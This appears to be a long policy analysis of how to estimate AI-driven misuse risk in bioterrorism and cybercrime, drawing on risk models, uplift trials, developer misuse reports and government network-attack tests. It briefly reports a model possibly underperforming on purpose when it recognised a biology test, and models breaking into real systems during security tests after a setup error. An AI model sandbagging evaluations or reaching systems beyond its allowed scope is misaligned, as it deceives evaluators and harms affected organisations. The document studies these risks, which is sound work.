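Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model how the number of steps in a biological attack affects who is likely to succeed. They assume a few powerful actors and a great many weak ones, with power improving the odds at every step. If an attack did happen, the culprit would probably be powerful, but weak actors quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits success the most.

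In an invented example, ten organisations each have a 90% chance of completing any step of an attack, and 10,000 individuals each have a 20% chance. If all of them tried a five-step attack, about six organisations and three individuals would succeed. If an AI model could reliably do two of the steps for anyone, about seven organisations and 80 individuals would succeed. A government that has spent decades watching a few capable groups would then miss most of the successful attackers.

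### Where the numbers come from

The arithmetic is easy, but analysts have to estimate the probabilities first. For biological attacks, GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* turns AI test results into risk estimates by combining historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. Analysts can use five main kinds of evidence, each of which can mislead them in a different way.

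Benchmarks are sets of tasks that measure what an AI model can do. They are cheap, and researchers can run the same tasks on every new model. But a score shows only that a model has an ability, and gives little idea of how often people would misuse it or how much damage they would do. Scores also stop being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, whether because the models have improved or because developers trained them on the questions. In early 2025, leading models solved about 20% of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. By mid-2026 the top score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the benchmark for that reason. An analyst can suspect a problem when models with similar scores perform very differently on realistic tasks, or when scores rise sharply without a similar rise in recorded harm.

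Longer simulations are more realistic, but testers can seldom run them many times. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten tries. Its true success rate could be anywhere from 3% to 56%, according to the interval that Anterola and colleagues give for such a result. Results also depend on how long testers let a model work. Allowing models to process ten times as much text improved their performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails a test may pass it if allowed to process more text.

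Uplift studies, which are controlled trials comparing people with and without an AI model, come closest to measuring what AI adds. They are slow and expensive, so they are often small, and developers may have released a better model by the time the results appear. The volunteers are not attackers, and researchers cannot ask an intelligence service to attack real targets with and without AI. The results can also be noisy. In Anthropic's biology trials, a newer model unexpectedly seemed slightly less helpful than its predecessor. That might have been chance, or the newer model might have recognised the test and performed below its ability.

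Even so, trials are likely to become more important. Jackson and colleagues expect records of attacks made without AI to become hard to find as AI spreads through ordinary work. Analysts will then have no natural baseline, but an experimenter can still create one by asking a group to work without AI.

Reports of real misuse show what people actually attempt, which laboratory tests cannot, but they leave out everyone who avoided detection. For example, a developer that studies its banned accounts learns only about the users it caught. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, attackers rarely publicise their failures, and public databases of software flaws typically do not record whether AI was involved.

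Because of these gaps, sources give different figures. People reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024, while an estimate from early 2026 put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year. The two are not strictly comparable because the worldwide figure includes spending on defence, but a regulator who counted only reported losses would still badly underestimate the problem.

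Experts can estimate numbers that nobody has measured, including those for AI models that do not exist yet. But their answers are beliefs based on the same tests and incident reports, and few people know both AI and, say, cybercrime well. Inconsistent answers can be a sign that the estimates are unreliable. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), one expert gave a figure for attackers with AI that was only a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was supposed to be.

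### SaferAI's cyber risk models

That study is the fullest application so far of a method for measuring misuse developed by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. Murray and colleagues chose nine scenarios from the 560 possible combinations of attackers, targets and types of attack in standard lists. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and the selection favoured attacks that were already common.

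For each scenario, Murray and colleagues split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year, because AI may affect these differently. The other two factors were the probability of success and the damage per success. They first estimated all four factors for attackers with no useful AI, using crime statistics and past cases, and had an expert review each risk model. As a check, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. They report that he objected to all three.

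They then linked the factors to benchmarks by asking experts to imagine an AI model that could reliably solve a particular task and everything easier, but would mostly fail at anything harder. The experts estimated each factor for attackers with full use of such a model, and did this for five tasks of increasing difficulty. Their answers form a curve relating benchmark score to estimated risk. When a developer releases a new model, an analyst can look up its score and read the estimated risk off the curve without consulting the experts again.

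This was laborious. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For every estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in between. They then discussed their answers as a group and estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used an AI model to simulate five experts with different backgrounds.

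To combine the answers, a computer picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times produced a spread of possible yearly losses.

With the best AI models of October 2025, estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most for phishing by amateurs. All four factors contributed, and none was the main cause in every scenario. Estimated losses fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline. This excluded the rare, very large losses and lowered the average, so part of the fall may come from the method.

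A larger reason to doubt the simulated experts is that, in the one scenario both groups estimated, the humans expected a much greater increase in risk, in some comparisons more than ten times as great. The two groups nearly agreed on probabilities but disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower. If the same is true of the other eight scenarios, their results are too low.

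Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They had little data on failed attacks, did not model how defenders would respond, and assumed attackers could get round any safeguard. They also estimated the number of attackers separately from the probability of success, although an attack that works more often should attract more people.

Rare, very large losses were another difficulty. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 successful attacks cost $10,000 and one costs $1 billion. The average is about $1 million, but someone who examined 100 attacks would probably see only $10,000 losses and take that as the average. Experts who estimate an average from experience can make the same mistake, so SaferAI's researchers recommend estimating rare, very large losses separately.

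Anterola and colleagues used a similar method to estimate that giving the public access to an AI model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) would add about $68 billion a year to cybercrime losses. Many of the inputs were their own assumptions, and they left out any benefit to defenders. Nearly three-quarters of the total came from common, low-skill attacks, against which they think AI defences are most mature. If those defences prevented 75% of the losses from these attacks, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

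Their broader conclusion is more robust. The extra harm from public access stayed above their benchmark of $1 billion a year across the whole range of plausible figures for existing cybercrime. To keep the harm below that benchmark, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them.

Jackson and colleagues expect analysts to need several risk models built on different assumptions. Two models might give very different dollar estimates of the damage and still rank the same protective measure as the most helpful. That ranking can be more useful than a precise damage figure to a regulator who has to set priorities.

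Researchers can eventually check cyber estimates against actual losses. If a risk model implies a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses hardly change, its builders have good reason to revise it. Nobody can check a biological estimate this way. Anterola and colleagues applied the same formula to biological attacks but stopped without a figure, because sophisticated attacks are so rare that there is no record of attempts, success rates or deaths to test it against.

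### Harms that nobody has listed

Every risk model leaves out the attacks that its builders did not think of. SaferAI favoured kinds of attack that had happened before when choosing its scenarios, and its researchers accept that a completely new kind would need a different approach. Jackson and colleagues suggest that their results may be lower bounds because current methods cover only some of the possible harms. A lower bound can help a regulator compare protective measures, but it cannot show that an AI model is safe. An estimate may not even be a lower bound if the risk model ignores defenders, since it may then overstate the risk from the attacks it includes.

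*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. A drug regulator mostly knows what could go wrong, such as liver damage, and has to estimate how likely a new drug is to cause it. With AI, the list of things that could go wrong is incomplete, and people tend to fill it in from past experience, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem.

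One proposal is for institutions to imagine disasters systematically. One team would write detailed accounts of catastrophes, including what might have prevented them. A second team, of insurance underwriters, would estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost, and decision-makers would combine the results. The two teams would repeat this regularly and learn from each other's work.

The US government already does something like this for terrorism. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive material over Atlanta, and specified the street corner and the direction of the wind. That much detail lets an insurer price the event, which it could hardly do from a general warning about radiological terrorism.

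Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to stay independent of each other, which is sensible because someone who has spent weeks inventing a disaster may come to find it likely. The exercise could also calm exaggerated fears, since a catastrophe that sounds plausible in outline may look far-fetched once somebody has to explain each step. But the underwriters would have no past claims to work from, so their figures would be expert judgements too. The writers also would not know how many possible disasters they had missed.

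## Judging the biological threat

With almost no past attacks to count, a regulator has to judge the biological threat from trials, test scores, a few reports of real use and the opinions of experts. These sources often seem to conflict, mostly because researchers have measured different abilities in different people.

### Why biology leads many lists

On 13 October 2026 Ken McCallum, who heads MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave his annual speech on threats to the country. According to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), he said the greatest concern about the misuse of AI was that terrorists might use it to develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens. He ranked this above misuse MI5 had already caught, such as potential attackers using AI to improve their reconnaissance. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes'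 on bioweapons* (2026) quotes him in its title. He also said, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), that the outcome he feared had not yet happened and that MI5 had launched an AI Threat Assessment Centre during the year. On 5 December, according to EconoTimes' *MI6 Chief Warns AI May Help Rogue Actors Develop Chemical Weapons* (2026), Blaise Metreweli, who heads the foreign intelligence agency MI6, warned that rogue actors might use AI to develop chemical, biological and autonomous weapons.

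Security services see plots that the public never hears about, so their fears deserve attention. But McCallum was ranking fears, and a regulator also needs to know how likely the event is and how much of that likelihood comes from AI.

Biology ranks so high mainly because a pathogen can spread by itself. In most attacks, the attacker's resources limit the harm from one success. A bomb, for example, injures only the people near it. Suppose an attacker infects 100 people with a contagious disease. If each patient infects 0.9 others on average, the outbreak dies out after about 1,000 cases. If each infects two, the same amount of work by the attacker leads to about 100,000 new cases in the tenth round of infections alone, unless people change their behaviour or doctors intervene.

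This reasoning does not apply to toxins or to diseases that rarely pass between people. The number of people they can kill depends on how much the attacker can make and spread, as with a chemical weapon. A regulator who puts "biological weapons" first is therefore mostly worried about contagious ones.

Contagion also deters some attackers, because nobody can control where an epidemic spreads. Hiebert, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism*, quotes the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, which judges that states remain unlikely to launch large biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. That leaves attackers who do not care where a disease spreads, or who want it to spread everywhere. Hiebert notes that lone attackers, terrorists and apocalyptic groups have repeatedly attempted biological attacks, with limited success.

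### What has held attackers back

Aum Shinrikyo's failure to make a biological weapon, despite its money and laboratories, is typical. People have rarely turned scientific theory into a working biological weapon, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. An attacker has to obtain a dangerous pathogen, keep it alive, produce enough of it, store it and spread it. According to a Belfer Center policy brief, the attacker must also handle dangerous material while avoiding detection, and commercially available tools and know-how from AI are probably not enough to overcome these difficulties.

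Experts disagree about how strong the barriers are. According to CNAS (2024), those who worry less accept that workable routes to a biological weapon may exist, but think building, storing and spreading one is far more complex than most people realise. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI enabled biological threats hype hazard and governance* reports that technical assessments of chatbots have ranged from serious alarm to the view that chatbots resemble an ordinary internet search. According to the paper, AI's usefulness is likely to vary with the stage of the work and the attacker's existing abilities, including the ability to absorb new knowledge.

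Chatbots and biological design tools also pose different dangers. A chatbot can give many more people access to knowledge that specialists already have, so it mainly affects how many people could attempt an attack. Biological design tools are specialised models trained on data such as protein structures or genomes. They mainly affect how bad the worst attack could be, because they might let a specialist make something that nobody could make before. As general models become better at science, one system may increasingly do the work of both. Almost all the public trials have tested whether chatbots help beginners.

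### Trials on paper and on screen

In a 2024 study, one of the first public comparisons, RAND, an American policy research organisation, had teams plan a biological attack on paper, some with only the internet and some with an AI model as well. There was no statistically significant difference in how workable their plans were. However, the models dated from 2023, and a small study can easily miss a modest effect. In 2025 other RAND researchers examined the advice that newer models gave, instead of comparing groups of people, and concluded that these models increased the risk of biological weapons. Both findings could be right, because the models had improved and the methods were different.

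Developers also changed their minds in 2025. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that by April OpenAI had reversed its earlier assessment and concluded that its models were close to being able to substantially increase the likelihood of bioterrorism. In May, Anthropic published a trial in which people using Claude Opus 4 performed 2.53 times as well as people without it on tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model with stricter safeguards. But trials of this kind had typically involved only eight to ten people, so one or two unusually able participants could change the result a good deal.

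*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, computer-based study of 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They were given hard problems from eight sets of questions and tasks. Ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated over two months between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long task, either with AI or without it. Participants with AI could consult several leading models of mid-2025 and check one against another, as a real attacker might.

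Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a plausible range from 2.6 to 6.9. Experts had answered four of the question sets using only the internet, and novices with AI beat them on three. That comparison somewhat favors the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Participants also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried, and a few found some of the published questions online. None of this seems enough to explain a fourfold difference.

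Despite the safeguards of the time, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a growing number of people could obtain enough rare knowledge to attempt harm. Their evidence supports this conclusion about access to knowledge, but the study did not require participants to make anything.

### The laboratory trial

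*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI also helps with the practical work. Between June and August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The virus they used does not cause disease. Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions.

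The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI. The models ran without the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous biological requests, so the trial measured the models' ability to help, separately from their safeguards.

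Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which group a participant was in. The researchers had pre-registered the trial, declaring in advance which result would count as the main one, so they could not choose the most striking one afterwards.

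The main result was the share of people who completed all three core tasks:

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

AI made no significant difference to the main result, but only nine people completed the core tasks, too few for a precise estimate. The data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. The trial is good evidence against a huge effect, such as a tenfold increase, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

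Other results suggest that AI did help a little. The group with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. It also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier, but the difference in that task's success rate was statistically significant only among people who attended regularly, and when researchers make several comparisons, one may look significant by luck. To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing that few people had finished. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it, so a larger share of the AI group might have finished with more time.

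In the group without AI, five near-beginners taught themselves the whole core sequence in eight weeks from ordinary websites and videos. Practised skill is a high barrier, but some people can overcome it without a teacher or a chatbot. These learners had advantages that an attacker would lack, including a well-stocked laboratory, legal materials and no need for secrecy. They also didn't have to obtain a dangerous pathogen, produce it in quantity or spread it.

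### Why the computer and laboratory results differ

Both studies tested beginners and used models of about the same age, but the computer-based study found a fourfold improvement, while the laboratory trial found almost none in its main result. This is partly because participants in a computer task only have to find the right answer, while those in a laboratory also have to carry out the work by hand. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, probably because a video shows how an experienced person handles the equipment.

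Errors also have worse consequences in a laboratory than in a test, where a wrong answer loses one mark. Using the wrong material can waste days, and a beginner may not realise that the advice was bad. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often recommended the wrong materials for another task, which involved designing DNA. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but they asked for the right ones about equally often.

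The studies also counted success differently. Zhang and colleagues measured how often people answered correctly, whereas the main result of the laboratory trial required people to succeed at several tasks. If AI raised a novice's chance of getting each step right from 10% to 40%, a novice who had to get five steps right in a row would still succeed only about 1% of the time. Almost all projects would fail despite the large improvement in test scores.

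Beginners were also poor at using the models. In the computer study, models working alone often scored higher than beginners using them, so the beginners were presumably ignoring or misusing some good advice. In the laboratory, people with AI came to think it less useful between the second and eighth weeks, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. AI could help beginners more, even with the same knowledge of biology, if users become more skilled or the models need less skilful questioning.

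### From the models of 2025 to those of late 2026

Models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, so some explanations for the laboratory result may be out of date. The most likely is bad advice about materials, which was a fault of the models. The work still requires steady hands. Users' poor questioning may matter less than it did, because present models can plan long tasks and ask for missing information themselves.

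According to EconoTimes, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that leading models had exceeded its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions but still struggled to complete a DNA-design task from beginning to end. This is close to the weakness that held people back in the laboratory trial. The institute cautioned that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real work. The finding is now a year old, a long time in this field.

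Developers have become less confident that their models are safe from biological misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that the company's 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. For today's models, the company writes that "the evidence is no longer certain". It has therefore released recent models, most notably Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use biological questions.

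That statement expresses doubt, not a finding that current models can help build a weapon. It also concerns trained people, whereas the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in 2025 were mainly meant to stop beginners from recreating known weapons. A model could be too weak to teach an expert anything and still help a beginner, so the same 2025 model could raise concern about beginners but not about experts.

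The laboratory trial now gives a rough idea of how much freely available AI might help a beginner. Open-weight models have generally trailed the best closed ones by less than a year, so by December 2026 anyone can probably download a model at least as capable as those the participants used, and it need not come with a working filter. The estimated factor of about 1.4 is therefore a reasonable starting point for what a beginner gains from such a model, though it is uncertain and newer open-weight models may help more. The best closed models can presumably do more, but their developers try harder to stop people using them for this purpose.

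Repeating the trial with current models would provide the most useful new evidence, although the first trial's results did not appear until six months after it ended. More generally, experts in discussions summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) warned that weak evaluations and poor data make it hard to set a credible baseline, track changes over time and design protections that will still work as AI improves.

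### Real use by trained scientists

Developers can sometimes see what real users attempt, which adds to the evidence from trials of what volunteers can do. Anthropic described five cases from 2026 in which people used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

| Type of user | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A platform serving dozens of life scientists, some linked to military institutions | Anthropic's filter blocked requests for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and Claude later helped to edit writing from the same research |
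| A researcher at an apparently credible institution, working on a pathogen with pandemic potential | The filter confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave limited and mostly clerical help |
| A customer of a reseller, seeking money for virus research at a state-associated laboratory | Claude drafted the entire grant application in about an hour, and the filter did not block it |
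| A researcher in a state-supported programme, who was looking for medicines among toxins | The work went ahead largely unhindered until Anthropic banned the account |
| A researcher in a national programme, who was redesigning toxins | The work went ahead largely unhindered until Anthropic banned the accounts |

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and says it cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such technical work. The scientists themselves may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

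Anthropic banned the users in the two toxin cases for using Claude from places where it does not offer the service, so the bans are not proof that it found a weapons project. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not regard the five cases as evidence that an attack with Claude's help is imminent. Anthropic's account is much more cautious than the reports of attempted weapons development that added to calls for regulation in autumn 2026.

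All five cases involved working scientists, not terrorist groups or lone beginners. Most had state support, and some probably had access to dangerous material. They had already overcome the barriers that stopped nearly everyone in the laboratory trial, so a trial of novices cannot show how much AI helps them. A government that worries only about amateurs could miss this group. But a state can already employ experts, so it is harder to judge how much AI adds. In the grant application, for instance, Claude may have saved a competent scientist a few weeks of writing without making any new experiment possible.

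Anthropic built its filter mainly to keep novices away from information about known weapons with catastrophic potential, and the filter worked as intended in the first two cases. It let the toxin research through by design, because blocking it would also have blocked work on painkillers and other medicines. Anthropic concludes that developers should offer their models' strongest biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution they have checked. Anthropic sells the models and chose which cases to publish, so its account is not neutral, but no other company had published comparable evidence.

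### Tacit knowledge and laboratory automation

Much of the sceptics' case rests on the tacit knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. An experienced biologist notices that cells look unhealthy, or that a liquid has the wrong texture, and often cannot explain how. If this judgement takes years to acquire, then it is the hardest part of making a weapon, and a chatbot that recites the literature helps only with the easiest part.

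Amodei replies that a model can guide a beginner through each difficulty as it comes up. The laboratory trial tested something close to this. Participants sent the models an average of 23 messages a day, and 60% uploaded images. The gains were modest, and participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so the sceptics were mostly right about the models of mid-2025.

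Automation is a more serious challenge to their case, because it could remove the need for hands-on laboratory skill. CNAS points to cloud laboratories, companies that run experiments for remote customers. Most screen orders for signs of malicious activity, but some do not. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, expects AI agents built for scientific work to lower the barriers further, since they can carry out several tasks on their own. An agent might design an experiment, order it from a cloud laboratory, read the results and try again. NTI adds that building a virus from an AI design is still far from trivial, though the technical barriers keep falling.

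Automation could turn a step in the harm chain that depends on skill into one that depends on money and a company's consent. The attacker would no longer need years of practice, but would need a company that does not ask questions, and would leave a record with it. Needing a company's consent may be a fairly good barrier, but only if every company screens its customers. The attacker would still have to store and release the pathogen, which no cloud laboratory offers to do.

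Tacit knowledge is a barrier today, as the sceptics say, but it might disappear in the way their critics describe. A trial in which novices could hand the practical work to an automated laboratory would show how far the barrier has weakened. Until someone runs one, a regulator has good reason to treat tacit knowledge as real protection that may not last.

### Putting a number on the risk

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that AI will probably increase both the number of attempts at catastrophic terrorism and the share that succeed. AI can advise an attacker much as an accomplice would, without the risk that an accomplice will talk. They are less sure that attacks will become more severe, because AI can help with planning but major physical obstacles to carrying out an attack remain. They think their assessment is most likely to be too low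 for biology. Their probabilities concern only the direction of each change, so an increase they rate "highly likely" could still be small.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried to estimate the size of the change. For a study it published in 2025, it asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong records how likely people were to cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 in a given year. The median expert's answers were:

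- 0.3% without a major advance in AI
- 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting
- 0.4% if AI had reached that level but governments and developers had put strong safeguards in place, including mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA

An epidemic of that size kills at least 100,000 people, so these figures imply at least 300, 1,500 and 400 expected deaths a year. The true numbers would be higher, because the worst epidemics could kill millions.

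Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists before 2030, but a model had already done so by the time the institute published their forecasts. Zhang and colleagues report that the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on the same test, even on questions within their own specialities. The risk has not necessarily risen to 1.5% a year, because the experts gave that figure before the laboratory trial, in which models of about this level barely changed how many beginners finished the work. Anyone who had assumed that a high score on the test meant practical help for beginners should probably lower their estimate for those models. They might then raise it again for the models of late 2026, which are considerably more capable and which no public trial of this kind has tested.

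The forecast is better evidence about how much safeguards could help than about the exact size of the risk. The experts thought that safeguards could remove most of the extra danger from AI. Participants in discussions summarised by the Federation of American Scientists were unsure how large the risk was, but were similarly confident that governments could reduce it now. They favoured several layers of defence, from controls on AI models to preparation for an outbreak in case prevention fails. Britain has begun to fund some of this. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen the country's resilience to biological threats, with up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. But the forecast of 0.4% assumed that DNA screening would be mandatory, and in Britain it remains voluntary.

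## Judging the cyberattack and fraud threats

Beginners in the laboratory trial had to do the physical work of growing cells, whatever advice a chatbot gave them. Cyberattacks and fraud require almost no physical work. A criminal chooses victims, writes messages or programs, breaks in or talks someone into paying, and sorts through what he steals. He does nearly all of this on a computer or phone, where an AI agent can do much of it for him. The claim that AI makes harm cheap therefore fits these two threats better than it fits biological attack.

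AI improves an attacker's chances far more when it can help with every step than when it can help with only some. In the earlier five-step chain, help with two steps raised the attacker's overall chance of success from about 3% to about 10%. If AI raises the chance of success at each of the five steps from 0.5 to 0.9, the overall chance is about 59%, or about 19 times the original.

A thief still has to collect the money without leading the police to himself, and the victim's security staff may still notice an intruder and shut him out.

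### What attackers use AI for

AI companies can see some of what criminals ask their models to do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They left out other banned accounts that lacked enough detail to match against a standard public catalogue of attackers' methods.

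Each account received a score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the user was, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how much damage the user did or could have done. The score adds these parts together, whereas the usual formula for risk multiplies its factors. Multiplication would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware with Claude but had not yet attacked anyone. Addition keeps such a person visible to investigators. The drawback is that the score only measures how worrying a case is, and does not predict whether an attack will succeed or how much damage it will do.

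The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second six months. Users' technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of their score (0.28), explaining about 8% of the variation. If AI were useful mainly to experts, the correlation would probably be stronger.

Most users wanted help preparing attacks. About 69% used Claude to build attack tools, and only 54 of the 832 used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. Those 54 averaged a score of 56, compared with 47 for all accounts. The highest score, 100, went to the group behind a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. This group used no more methods than dozens of medium-risk users, but it had built software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little human direction.

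These figures come from one company, so they leave out criminals who run open-weight models on their own computers. The scores also depend partly on Anthropic's own safety classifiers, programs that flag suspicious requests.

Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise, and it could account for all of it. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers use Claude in each half of the year. Anthropic catches 400 of the low-risk attackers both times, but catches 200 of the higher-risk ones in the first half and 500 in the second. The higher-risk share of banned accounts then rises from 33% to 56%, although the attackers have not changed. The users' requests also shifted over the year, away from building tools and towards work inside victims' networks, which suggests a real change, though investigators who had become better at spotting that work would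 see the same shift.

Anthropic's report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 supports the same view. In most of its cyber cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and looked through the stolen data. The attackers included suspected state spies, criminals seeking money and a political activist. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* also reports that two people, whom Anthropic described as undergraduates, targeted roughly 50 organisations.

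Some of the damage was large. One group stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records. Another broke into a single software supplier and took data from about 200 of its customers. Some breaches took two or three hours. Anthropic judges that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The cases show what a few people can now do, but they are weak evidence about the typical criminal, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and had no comparison group. None of these attackers used Anthropic's strongest models.

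### Tests on simulated networks

Governments test the strongest models on simulated company networks. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on its small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for models to find, so a model had to discover its own way in.

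AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models managed it in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
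| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in the headline refer to the fastest run, which cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, so its true success rate on this network is probably at least 74%, though the sample is small. Both successful models also did original security research, forming theories about the network, testing them and building their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks.

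The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with those safeguards on and reserves a more permissive version for approved security specialists. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended, though it did not give them login details. The result is therefore better evidence of what an intruder can do after gaining some access than of whether one can break in from outside. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search.

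The most important condition is that the network had automatic security controls but no staff to notice an intruder and respond. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) shows how much that response can matter. It describes an exercise in which human testers from the US government's cybersecurity agency got into both a water facility and a government organisation. The water facility quickly detected them and cut them off, while the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. The simulated network is more like the government organisation, and many real organisations probably are too.

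A second set of tests used real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite", so the best-protected targets may still be out of reach, at least for GPT-6 Astra. But the institute considers that its results support rating both models "Critical", OpenAI's highest cyber rating, which applies to a model that can invent and carry out a complete attack on a well-protected target from only a general goal.

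Safeguards on OpenAI's products will not help once people can download an equally capable model. If open-weight models stay about seven months behind in cyber ability, that could happen by about mid-2027. Such a model may cost very little to run. According to The Decoder, a test run of the same length on the easier network cost the institute about $85 with one of Anthropic's older models and $1.19 with an open-weight model.

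Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also got into real systems by mistake during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means. In four cases that Anthropic disclosed, testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected the models to the internet. These were malfunctions, because nobody meant the models to attack a real organisation. The remedy also differs from the remedy for crime, since a laboratory can isolate its tests. The incidents are relevant to misuse in one respect, because they show that the models' abilities work on real, poorly protected systems.

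### Counting the losses

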